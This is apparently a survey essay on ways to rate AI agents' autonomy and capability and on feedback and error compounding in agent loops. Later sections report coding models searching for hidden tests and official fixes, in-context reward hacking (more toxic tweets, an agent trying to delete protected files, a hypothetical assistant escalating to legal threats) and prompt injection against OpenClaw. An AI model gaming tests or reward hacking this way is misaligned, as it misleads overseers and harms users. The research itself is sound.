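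Suppose an email assistant attempts a hundred tasks, such as moving a trip or settling a disputed invoice. It completes 55% of them alone (level 5), 72% when the user can approve or refuse its actions (level 4), and 84% when the user also answers its questions (level 3). The assistant's level is the highest one at which its success rate meets the threshold, so raising the threshold can lower its level.

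- At T = 80%, only s₃ = 84% is high enough, so the assistant is at L3.
- At T = 70%, s₄ = 72% is high enough, and it is at L4.
- At T = 50%, it passes alone and is at L5.

A better model that completes 81% of the tasks alone would move the assistant from L3 to L5 at the 80% threshold, and easier tasks could have the same effect. A more knowledgeable standby user might lower the measured level if evaluators started with a round that allowed a lot of help and stopped there. The user's help could raise the success rate in that round without changing the unaided score. Feng and colleagues' procedure guards against this by running another round with less help after each success.

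The method makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability, which the scale was meant to exclude. But the developer's design still sets the highest level the agent can get, and capability determines how far below that it falls. Suppose the code makes the assistant wait for approval before it sends any message, and every task requires sending one. In the round without help, it will stall on every task, however good its model is, so it can't score above L4.

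An agent with no way to contact its user is at L5 by definition, but the procedure can fail to assign it any level. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the agent completes only 55% of the tasks alone, it fails the first round. The later rounds don't change the result because the user can't assist it.

Feng and colleagues describe two different quantities. They first say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests* to complete a task, but then define the assisted evaluation by the minimum involvement it *needs* to pass. A strong model under cautious instructions may request far more help than it needs, and an overconfident one may request too little. Counting requests would come closer to their definition of autonomy. Measuring need shows how much help the agent must have to do acceptable work, which is more useful to someone deciding how much freedom to allow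 it, including a body that issues the autonomy certificates they propose. An evaluator could report both numbers from the same test.

### One ladder for many functions

The oldest objection to these scales is that a machine does many things at once, and people may supervise each of them differently. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, raised this objection in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) after reviewing many studies of levels of autonomy that the Department of Defense had paid for. It concluded that the levels were "not particularly helpful" to designers and even counterproductive. For example, an unmanned aircraft may take off and fly between waypoints by itself while people decide what it should look for, and this division of work can change during the mission. A single level for the aircraft hides these differences and changes, and it draws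 designers' attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together.

The board argued that Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, and that it was military planners who had turned it into a roadmap in which each level was a harder goal than the last.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), agreed with the board and added that the levels are not always in a clear order. They distinguished a machine's self-sufficiency (its ability to look after itself) from its self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them. Because a failure would have been so expensive, a large team of engineers directed them closely. A single number can't distinguish this case from the opposite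 one, in which a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify.

The objection applies to the all-accounts assistant, which might file newsletters without asking (L5), get approval before sending replies (L4), consult its user about flights (L3), and use the bank account only on her instructions (L1). *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) rates an uneven system by its lowest level across all areas, so an agent at level 3 in running experiments but level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses is at level 2. This rule is sensible for certifying that a system has a certain ability in every area, but it works badly for rating risk. If the assistant consulted its user about every email yet paid bills without asking, the rule would give it a low level because of the emails, even though the payments were the greatest danger.

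Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already suggested keeping the levels but assigning one to each function. Products do something similar when they require approval for only some tool calls. Assigning levels separately answers much of the objection, and a designer could also change them from one phase of a task to the next. But a buyer comparing two assistants with twenty tools each has to read forty levels.

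Defenders of a single scale can reply that regulators and managers need something simpler. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to sort a company's agents by risk, and it cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation and industry practice. The SAE example is persuasive for cars, but driving is one activity with a fairly short list of parts, which gives "all driving functions" a definite meaning. There is no comparable list behind "all tasks" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.4 and A.5 when an assistant handles whatever arrives in a mailbox.

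Levels have also proved useful in experiments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of sharing a control task between people and a computer, to test whether intermediate levels keep operators involved. People gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but only during normal operation. They recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. These results support studying intermediate levels, but they also support the critics, because the effects depended on which function the computer had taken over.

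Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate scales, so more of one need not mean less of the other, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. Feng and colleagues' levels make this combination hard to describe. For example, a coding agent might never ask for approval, while its user can stop it, correct it or take over at any time. It isn't at L5, because the user can intervene, and L4 fits poorly because the agent never seeks approval. The user can take over, as at L2, but she does none of the planning and may do none of the work.

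## Descriptions along several dimensions

Some researchers rate each agent on several scales without combining the ratings into a single ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the result an *agentic profile*. A profile can show that one agent acts more freely than another but can affect far less.

### Lambert's six steps

Lambert's Interconnects essay put agents in a single order, from simplest to most complex:

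1. one language model with one tool, such as a chatbot with web search
2. one model with several tools, such as ChatGPT with plugins
3. several models that work together in a single pass, with or without tools
4. a loop that calls models again and again
5. general access to a screen, keyboard or command line
6. future agents that no longer belong to any single computer

As Lambert conceded, this order mixes the range of actions open to an agent with the restrictions on it. Only some of the steps necessarily widen that range. Adding a second tool does, and so does adding a command line, which lets an agent do almost everything a person could do at that computer. Combining models or adding a loop doesn't necessarily let the software do anything new. None of the six steps involves a restriction, so a coding agent that must get permission for every command is at step 5, while a mail assistant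 with one tool for reading messages and one for deleting them is at step 2, even if it deletes messages without asking.

### Four questions from reinforcement learning

Lambert also proposed four questions for describing any agent, which he adapted from a framework he had helped to write. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, list four choices that the designer of a reinforcement-learning system makes, and they pair each with a risk. (They also link each choice to a kind of feedback.)

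| Design choice | Risk | Lambert's question for any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon: how far ahead the agent plans | inappropriate flow of information | How long can it run, and how does it plan over time? |
| Defining rewards: what the agent learns to maximize | reward hacking | What counts as success? |
| Pruning information: which states and actions the agent works with | regulatory capture | What information goes in and out? |
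| Training multiple agents: who else learns in the same environment | Goodhart's law | Is it meant to deal with other agents? |

Self-driving cars illustrate the choice of horizon. If the horizon is too short, a car may learn to brake hard just before every stop sign. If it is too long, the car may crawl along to prepare for a busy intersection miles ahead. A longer horizon also brings more of the surrounding world into the system, so information may pass between parties who would not normally share it (the "inappropriate flow" in the table).

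The example of reward hacking uses a maze. At each step the agent's reward is −‖x − g‖², where x is its position and g is the goal, so the reward rises as the agent gets closer. The formula doesn't include the maze, and the agent learns to go around it instead of through it.

Limiting the information a system uses makes learning easier. A self-driving car, for example, might keep a standard distance from everyone on the road instead of watching pedestrians' eyes to predict who will cross. Gilbert and colleagues worry that if one company's system dominated the roads, the authorities might redesign them to suit the information that system uses. This would be a form of what economists call regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

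Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops working once others adapt to it. Agents that learn from one another can adapt before any human regulator steps in. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to each other and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss.

Since most language-model agents don't learn while they run, Lambert replaced "rewards" with "utility" and asked whether an agent interacts with others, not whether it trains with them. His questions can describe a finished agent whose training is secret, but not all the risks of learning agents apply to it. An agent with a fixed policy can't find a loophole by trial and error while it runs, although it can still follow an instruction too literally, for example by archiving every message to "clean" an inbox. The risk of inappropriate information flow applies more directly. An assistant with access to all of its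 user's accounts needs to know about a hospital appointment to plan a trip two months ahead, and it might mention the appointment to the hotel.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales

Lambert's questions produce descriptions in words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy (using the levels they adapted from those for cars), efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

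*Efficacy* is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. Its level depends on how much control the agent has and how consequential the environment is. A simulated environment is a contained space that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, as when a doctor acts on its advice. In a physical environment, the agent moves objects itself.

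| Environment | Agent only observes | Minor control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once an agent can do more than observe, the matrix gives one step of control the same weight as one step toward the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer it as initial guidance, accept that the weights may need to change, and suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility. A bigger gap is that the matrix has no separate row for software acting on live accounts. An assistant that buys a plane ticket, for example, acts without a human intermediary but doesn't move any objects.

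The other two scales describe the goals an agent can pursue and the breadth of its abilities.

| Level | Goal complexity: the agent can | Generality: the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pursue no goal | perform no task |
| 1 | pursue one goal fairly directly | master one specific task |
| 2 | pursue one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | master closely related tasks, such as board games |
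| 3 | split a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly | work in domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | balance and sequence many subgoals, some of them hard | work in most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | do every human cognitive task |

In 2025 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled four systems, which now serve mainly as a historical record.

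| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chose its moves without supervision, so it has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5, but it ranks lower on every other dimension. Waymo's car has the highest efficacy because it moves through real traffic and its mistakes are hard to undo, but it can do little besides drive.

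### A current agent: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its main case study. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late April 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It can run commands, change files and call outside services. It keeps a record of its state between conversations, and its owner can choose which language model it uses.

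Applied to these facts, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales give a range instead of a point:

- *Autonomy: A.3 to A.4.* OpenClaw can carry out a complex goal from start to finish, but an owner can also keep the important decisions.
- *Efficacy: E.3 to E.4.* Its changes to a computer can be substantial and lasting. The level depends on whether unmediated action online counts as mediated or physical.
- *Goal complexity: GC.4.* It breaks large goals into many steps and coordinates them.
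- *Generality: G.3 to G.4.* The level depends mostly on the model its owner picks.

OpenClaw's profile resembles that of Claude 3.5 with tools but scores higher on three dimensions. The profile doesn't cover security, which has caused OpenClaw the most trouble. The agent can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send messages, so a successful prompt injection can make it leak that data. Investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills (add-ons) in its marketplace.

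Li and colleagues use a different profile with six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy and deployment. They applied it to eight platforms, and no two had the same profile. This is unsurprising, since six axes with only three categories each would allow 729 profiles. None of the eight both ran on the user's own machine and had security good enough for a large company, a more useful result that a single ranking would not have revealed.

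### Other lists of dimensions

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They are the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how (*underspecification*), affects the world with no person in between (*directness of impact*), acts as if designed to achieve a quantifiable objective (*goal-directedness*), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time (*long-term planning*). A more agentic system would need only a topic to compile a literature review, whereas someone using a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the notes.

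Chan and colleagues deliberately left out autonomy because they think the word combines things worth separating. Their example is a factory robot that runs for long periods without an operator but affects only the product it is making. They call it autonomous but deny that it has agency. By their definitions, though, the robot's impact is quite direct. It lacks agency because its instructions are specific and its plans short, so direct impact alone is not enough for agency.

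*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment measurably, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some awareness of its state between interactions. Systems that qualify are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions of "agenticness".

| What it concerns | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
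|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without a person | directness of impact | autonomy | autonomy |
| Effect on the surroundings | directness of impact | efficacy | environmental interaction |
| Goals and plans | underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | goal complexity | goal-directed behavior |
| Breadth of tasks | – | generality | – |
| Memory over time | – | – | temporal coherence |
| Improvement with experience | – | – | learning and adaptation |

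Bent rates a typical language-model personal assistant as intermediate on four dimensions but only at the threshold for learning, because it updates little besides stored preferences. A robot vacuum cleaner is also intermediate on autonomy, because it works alone, and on temporal coherence, because it remembers its map, but it is at the threshold for goals and environmental interaction.

The separate dimension for memory is unusual. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 papers on governing agents and found "temporal coherence" only in Bent's, although other authors discussed memory under different names. The dimension is useful for describing language-model agents, because two agents may have the same tools and model but differ greatly in what they retain from earlier sessions.

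### Two email assistants at the same level

Suppose the filing assistant and the all-accounts assistant both run at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, so neither ever consults its user. The table below compares them on the other dimensions, using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels where they exist.

| | Filing assistant | All-accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L5 | L5 |
| Efficacy | E.2: a misplaced message matters only if the user misses it | at least E.3: it spends money and makes commitments |
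| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 |
| Running time | seconds per message | continuous, with plans that last for weeks |
| Success | the message is where the user would have put it | hard to define: a cheap flight, a free evening, a satisfied client |
| Information | a message in, a folder name out | mail, calendar and bank data in; messages, bookings and payments out |
| Other agents | none | perhaps an airline's booking agent |
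| Memory | none between messages | preferences and unfinished tasks |
| Learning | none | updates to stored preferences |

The filing assistant would not even qualify as an agent under Bent's requirements, because it makes no multi-step plans and treats each message separately.

The two assistants also need different safeguards. An undo button would fix most of the filing assistant's mistakes, and requiring approval for every message would defeat the assistant's purpose. The all-accounts assistant needs a spending limit and rules about which information it may pass to whom. A buyer can learn from their L5 rating only that neither assistant will ask before acting.

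But in this example, all the other dimensions rise together. One extra score for the harm an assistant could do would have distinguished the two almost as well as nine extra rows. The case for a long profile depends on how often assistants score high on some dimensions and low on others.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

Rating an agent separately on each dimension makes sense only if one dimension can change without the others changing. The dimensions should also be close to uncorrelated among the agents people actually build, because otherwise some ratings would largely predict the others and the longer description would add little.

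The first kind has good support. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, treats autonomy, goal complexity and the range of actions as separate. It holds that autonomy depends on how people configure a system, not on its tools. The scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary an AI's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. This shows that the dimensions can be separated in written scenarios, but separating them in a working product is harder.

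Some definitions rule out even this. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, for example, ties autonomy to task complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales also overlap. An A.1 system can do a single task by itself and an A.2 system can do a range of tasks, so part of the autonomy scale measures breadth. Feng and colleagues' levels avoid this problem, which is why they work better in a profile than alone.

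A harder problem is that the dimensions tend to be correlated in real agents. Bent describes her dimensions as interconnected, since better memory helps an agent model its environment and learning helps it form more complex goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that adding reasoning to a model can raise both autonomy and goal complexity. In their four profiles, no system has higher efficacy but lower goal complexity than another. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, and exceptions are easy to design. A controller that only opens a dam's gates at a certain water level would have a simple goal and great physical power. Such exceptions are the best reason to keep the dimensions separate, because a score based on the usual correlation would underestimate these systems.

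The tests also overlap. Lassiter and Bent assign existing measures to Bent's five dimensions. They list "outcome consistency" under environmental interaction and "reliability" under learning and adaptation. Evaluators measure outcome consistency by repeating each task and calculating how much the success rate varies, and they calculate reliability in nearly the same way. Tool use also appears under both dimensions. An agent that improves on one of these tests could therefore rise on two scales.

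### Whether raters agree

Bent calls her example ratings "purely illustrative", and she, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, says the dimensions still need proper metrics. Their profiles leave plenty of room for disagreement. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at E.1 because it can't change the rules of Go. But they also write that it shows complete mastery within the game, which a second rater might reasonably call comprehensive control of a simulated environment, or E.3.

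Related studies suggest that such disagreements would be common. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks. Alpha was 0.54 for how far current AI could automate a task and 0.51 for how much human involvement the task needed, even though extra reviews had kept the ratings of each task close together. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Alpha was 0.44 for the choice among all four options and 0.54 for whether the agent should act or not.

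Raters disagree much less about facts than about judgments. The Index by Staufer and colleagues records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, such as whether it has an emergency stop, and reviewers found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 entries. The comparison somewhat favors the Index, because its reviewers checked existing entries instead of making their own. Still, a profile would probably be more reliable if raters recorded facts, such as whether the agent has write access, can spend money or keeps a memory, and a published rule converted these facts into levels.

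### Regulating without a single number

A regulator who uses profiles can no longer rank all agents in a single order. One profile is clearly higher than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems form six pairs, and this rule ranks three of them. Claude with tools is above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo is above AlphaGo. The other three pairs, including Waymo and Claude, can't be ranked this way.

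Adding up the levels would not restore a sensible order, because the levels are only ranks and a step on one scale may not equal a step on another. Waymo would score 14 and Claude 13, but these totals let Claude's greater generality offset the fact that it doesn't drive a car through traffic.

Another option is to require a minimum on every dimension. Staufer and colleagues do this to decide which agents belong in their Index. An agent must have enough autonomy, pursue complex goals, be able to change its environment and handle a variety of tasks. This suits a catalogue of general-purpose agents. But a law that used the same test would exempt a specialized agent that trades shares without supervision, however much money it could lose.

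Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would instead tie each dimension to a different duty. Greater autonomy would require closer monitoring, and greater efficacy would require stronger safety measures. More complex goals would require better ways to check what an agent is pursuing, while generality would help decide whether rules should cover one industry or many. This approach needs no overall score, but each duty still needs its own threshold, so companies could dispute four thresholds instead of one.

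Governments have tried both approaches. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. Raji and Bashir point out that Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, has no such tiers. It lists kinds of harm that organizations should limit in advance, including unauthorized actions and data breaches. But the framework is a governance model for organizations to follow, and a clear line matters more in a law with penalties. Inside a company, Zheng and colleagues kept their permission scale to five levels so reviewers could apply it consistently to many different systems.

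Profiles also go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly in each setting where people use them, since new tools or memory can change a profile even if the underlying model stays the same. OpenClaw's owners can add a skill or switch models at any time, so a regulator could at best certify a range of profiles for it.

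## Feedback within a task

Two agents with the same profile can still differ in what changes as a result of their actions. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback and illustrate each with a thermostat.

An ordinary thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. The furnace warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. In this *control feedback*, the thermostat's actions change in response to its measurements, but the rule connecting them stays the same. A smart thermostat can also record how steady the temperature stays and adjust how quickly it switches on the furnace. Its rule then changes with experience, which is *behavioral feedback*. If many homes install smart thermostats, they may change people's idea of a comfortable home and the load on a region's power grid. This is *exogenous feedback*, in which the surrounding world changes in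 response to the system.

| Feedback | Channel | Dynamics | Part of the specification | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | agent–environment | reaction | actions | turns on the furnace when the room is cold |
| Behavioral | explore–exploit | evaluation | rewards | adjusts its own rule for turning it on |
| Exogenous | environment–domain | drift | states, observations | changes how a region uses power |

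"Explore–exploit" refers to a learner's choice between trying something new and repeating what has worked. The "domain" is the real setting where people use the system, not the simplified environment its designers specified.

An email assistant can take part in all three feedback loops. When it finds Thursday full on the calendar and looks up Friday, it is using control feedback, the only one of the three that happens within a single task. Its developer might also train the next model on users' corrections, and colleagues might word their requests differently once they know that software reads them.

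### A fixed policy and a growing context

A simple thermostat needs only the current temperature, but a language-model agent acts on everything in its prompt. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write this as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action aₜ in the context cₜ. The context is the whole history so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Each o is an observation, such as the result of a tool call. The policy π stays the same throughout the run because nobody updates the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Only the context changes, gaining one action and one observation at each step. The same observation can lead to different actions, depending on the rest of the context. When the calendar assistant learns that Friday at ten is free, it will offer that time if the context contains a colleague's request for a meeting, but if the user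 only asked whether she was busy, it will just tell her.

The wording of a result affects how well the model can use it. In an example from *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a model playing a text game planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The error message identified the failed command and listed twelve that the game would accept, and the model's next plan took the spork from the open chest. A bare error message would have stated only that the command was not admissible.

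Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) and found that a record of a failed tool call made them more likely to repeat it. The odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8. Commercial agents generally use far larger models, so the result mainly matters to developers who want to run agents on phones or other small devices.

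### Workflows, checks and loops

How much a result can affect what happens next depends on whether the system is a workflow or an agent, as Anthropic's 2024 guide defines those terms.

| Design | What chooses the next step | If Thursday is full | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | the code | the assistant declines, because no step looks at another day | an early error passes through every later step |
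| Workflow with checks | the code, depending on a test | the code sends the request to a step that looks up Friday | the tests cover only problems the programmer expected |
| Free loop | the model | the model looks up Friday, then next week, or asks the colleague | the model may choose badly or never stop |

The guide describes two kinds of check. A *gate* is ordinary code that tests an intermediate result. It could, for example, compare the date in a draft reply with the date in the original message. In an *evaluator-optimizer* workflow, one model call writes a draft and another criticizes it, and these steps repeat until the result is acceptable. Anthropic suggests this workflow for tasks such as literary translation, where the criteria are clear and criticism demonstrably improves the text.

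Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. A free loop costs more and gives errors more chances to build up, so it makes sense mainly when nobody can predict the number of steps. Developers can also put gates inside a loop, so that the model chooses what to do but the scaffold still compares the dates before sending anything. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert describes the filing assistant as close to a standard control problem without online learning. A fixed workflow is enough for that assistant.

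### ReAct and Reflexion

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") was an early version of the free loop. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with a few handwritten examples in which thoughts alternated with actions and their results. A thought added text to the context, such as a plan or a reminder of what remained to be done, but did not affect the environment.

On two tests of decision-making, a set of household text games and a simulated shop, ReAct's success rates were 34 and 10 percentage points higher than those of systems trained specifically for such tasks. It did better than the same model reasoning without a search tool at verifying claims (60.9% against 56.3%), but worse on questions that required several Wikipedia articles (27.4% against 29.4%). Among sampled failures on those questions, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without search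 and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, often with the model repeating the same thoughts and actions.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for these gains. It found that performance in the household games came from how closely the examples resembled the tasks, and that alternating thoughts with actions contributed nothing. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, could make the method perform worse.

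*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop across repeated attempts at one task. After each attempt, an evaluator scored the result and a language model wrote a short lesson about what had gone wrong. The scaffold added the lesson to the context of the next attempt, usually keeping at most three lessons. An agent using this method solved 130 of the 134 household tasks within twelve rounds, while ReAct alone stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On a standard programming test, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4.

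These results depended on favorable conditions. The researchers reset the household games after every failure, and in the Wikipedia test they checked the agent's answers against a key and told it whether it had failed. An email assistant can't take back a message to a client and try again, and it has no answer key.

Current agents keep the loop but depend much less on handwritten examples. Developers train models to work in it, as *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents. Developers have also learned to be careful with self-criticism. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's corrections get worse when its critic has the same blind spots, and reflection can't supply a fact that the model lacks. A failed test or a search result can supply new information.

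### Notes an agent writes to itself

Suppose the calendar assistant's user twice moves a nine o'clock meeting to later in the day. The assistant saves a note, "Don't offer times before ten," and follows it from then on. Its behavior has changed because of how its past actions turned out, which suggests behavioral feedback, but its weights are the same, which suggests control feedback.

Shinn and colleagues define the policy as the agent's memory together with the model's parameters, so by their definition the note changes the policy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) applies the three kinds of feedback to chatbots and mentions better prompts and further training as examples of behavioral feedback. A saved note is in effect a change to the prompt. In Yao and colleagues' notation, however, the note is more context for the same function π, so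 the feedback is control feedback.

This last argument would also apply to a program that updates its own weights by a fixed procedure, since such a program is a fixed function of its complete history. If that were enough to make its feedback count as control feedback, behavioral feedback would not exist. The distinction between control and behavioral feedback is useful only if some of what the agent carries forward counts as part of its rule.

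The end of the task is a reasonable boundary between control feedback and behavioral feedback. "Thursday is full" helps the assistant finish its current task, so it is control feedback. "Don't offer times before ten" comes from an evaluation of earlier actions and applies to later tasks, so it is behavioral feedback without training. A client's phone number is only a stored observation, even if it lasts for years, because it doesn't tell the assistant how to act.

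Even so, notes differ from training in practice. A user can read and delete a note, and the note affects only her assistant. The model may also ignore the note, or have recorded the wrong lesson in it. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, gave written advice to two small models playing text games. Advice from people raised their success rate by 5.0 points, which suggests the models could follow good advice, but advice generated from the agents' own runs did not reliably help.

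### How errors add up

If an agent's errors are independent and never corrected, it completes N steps with probability pᴺ, where p is its success rate per step. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting error, and the success rate rises to 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives ln(s)/ln(p) as the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. The table uses this formula with s = 50%.

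| Share of errors repaired | Lasting errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 | 37% | 69 |
| half | 1 in 200 | 61% | 138 |
| nine in ten | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 6,931 |

A small improvement in accuracy or repair can therefore make much longer tasks possible. But the calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and repairs that leave no damage, and each of these assumptions can fail.

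Sinha and colleagues tested the first two with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. When they put wrong totals into the history, the model made more new mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering mostly did not. The best of these in 2025, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

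Reasoning models don't have a constant error rate either. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared a task with a version that had twice as many steps. The models did worse on the same first steps when those steps were part of the longer task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. Accuracy of 99% on ten-step tasks may therefore overestimate accuracy on a hundred-step task.

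Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes as it works. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that the risk is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. In 2026 he concluded that it probably declines as the task goes on. Zhao shows that researchers can't determine this from success rates on tasks of different lengths. If some tasks are much harder than others, most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones. The curve of average success against task length then flattens, as it would if the risk declined during each task, even if the risk within every task is constant.

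The third assumption concerns repairs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Nothing in the loop made it check whether the message had reached the right person.

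They also analyzed 95 failed runs of systems that combine several agents. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and an agent acknowledged it in the other 19. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

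These figures don't show how often agents repair their errors, because a run saved by a repair would usually have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. The figures also rely on a language model's annotations. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the error's origin within one step of it, but no one has yet annotated the runs using the same instructions as the model. The study does show that putting evidence in the context isn't enough to make an agent use it.

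In a test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of results that were wrong yet plausible. Trying to fix an error can cause further harm. If the all-accounts assistant buys a ticket and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may buy a second one. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

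### Why checkable tasks suit agents

Anthropic's guide attributes agents' success at programming partly to automated tests. A good test raises the share of errors that the agent notices, and the agent can usually undo an edit to a file. The all-accounts assistant can run a few similar checks, such as confirming that a booking exists and that the dates match, but it has no test for whether a client found its message rude.

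A wrong check can make the result worse. Chen and colleagues gave models programming problems in which some of the test results were false. In one case, a model's first program passed all 16 correct hidden tests. After feedback from a false test, the model rewrote the program. The new version passed the false test but failed most of the hidden ones. Both open and proprietary models made this kind of mistake.

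An agent can also try to pass a test without doing the work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the disk for hidden tests. Gui attributes this behavior to training in environments where such searches had worked. Having tests is a good reason to use an agent only if the tests are correct and the agent can't get around them.

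### In-context reward hacking

Feedback can push an agent toward its stated goal at the expense of things its user didn't think to mention. Pan and colleagues named this *in-context reward hacking* in 2024. Unlike ordinary reward hacking, which happens in training and changes the model's weights, it requires only a fixed model that receives the results of its earlier attempts.

Suppose a user tells her email assistant to get overdue invoices paid. The assistant sends a polite reminder and gets no answer, then sends a firm one and gets a payment. With both results in its context, it sends the next customer a threat of legal action. It is getting better at collecting payments, but the user may lose the customer.

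*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context reward hacking as a rise in helpfulness and a fall in safety between the start of a run and a later point. It reports that in experiments by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 made tweets more toxic as it tried to increase engagement, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

Wan and colleagues then ran two tests on four models. In the first, a model revised tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, and software measured the tweets' toxicity. In the second, agents used tools in a simulated environment, and GPT-4 judged whether their actions were unsafe.

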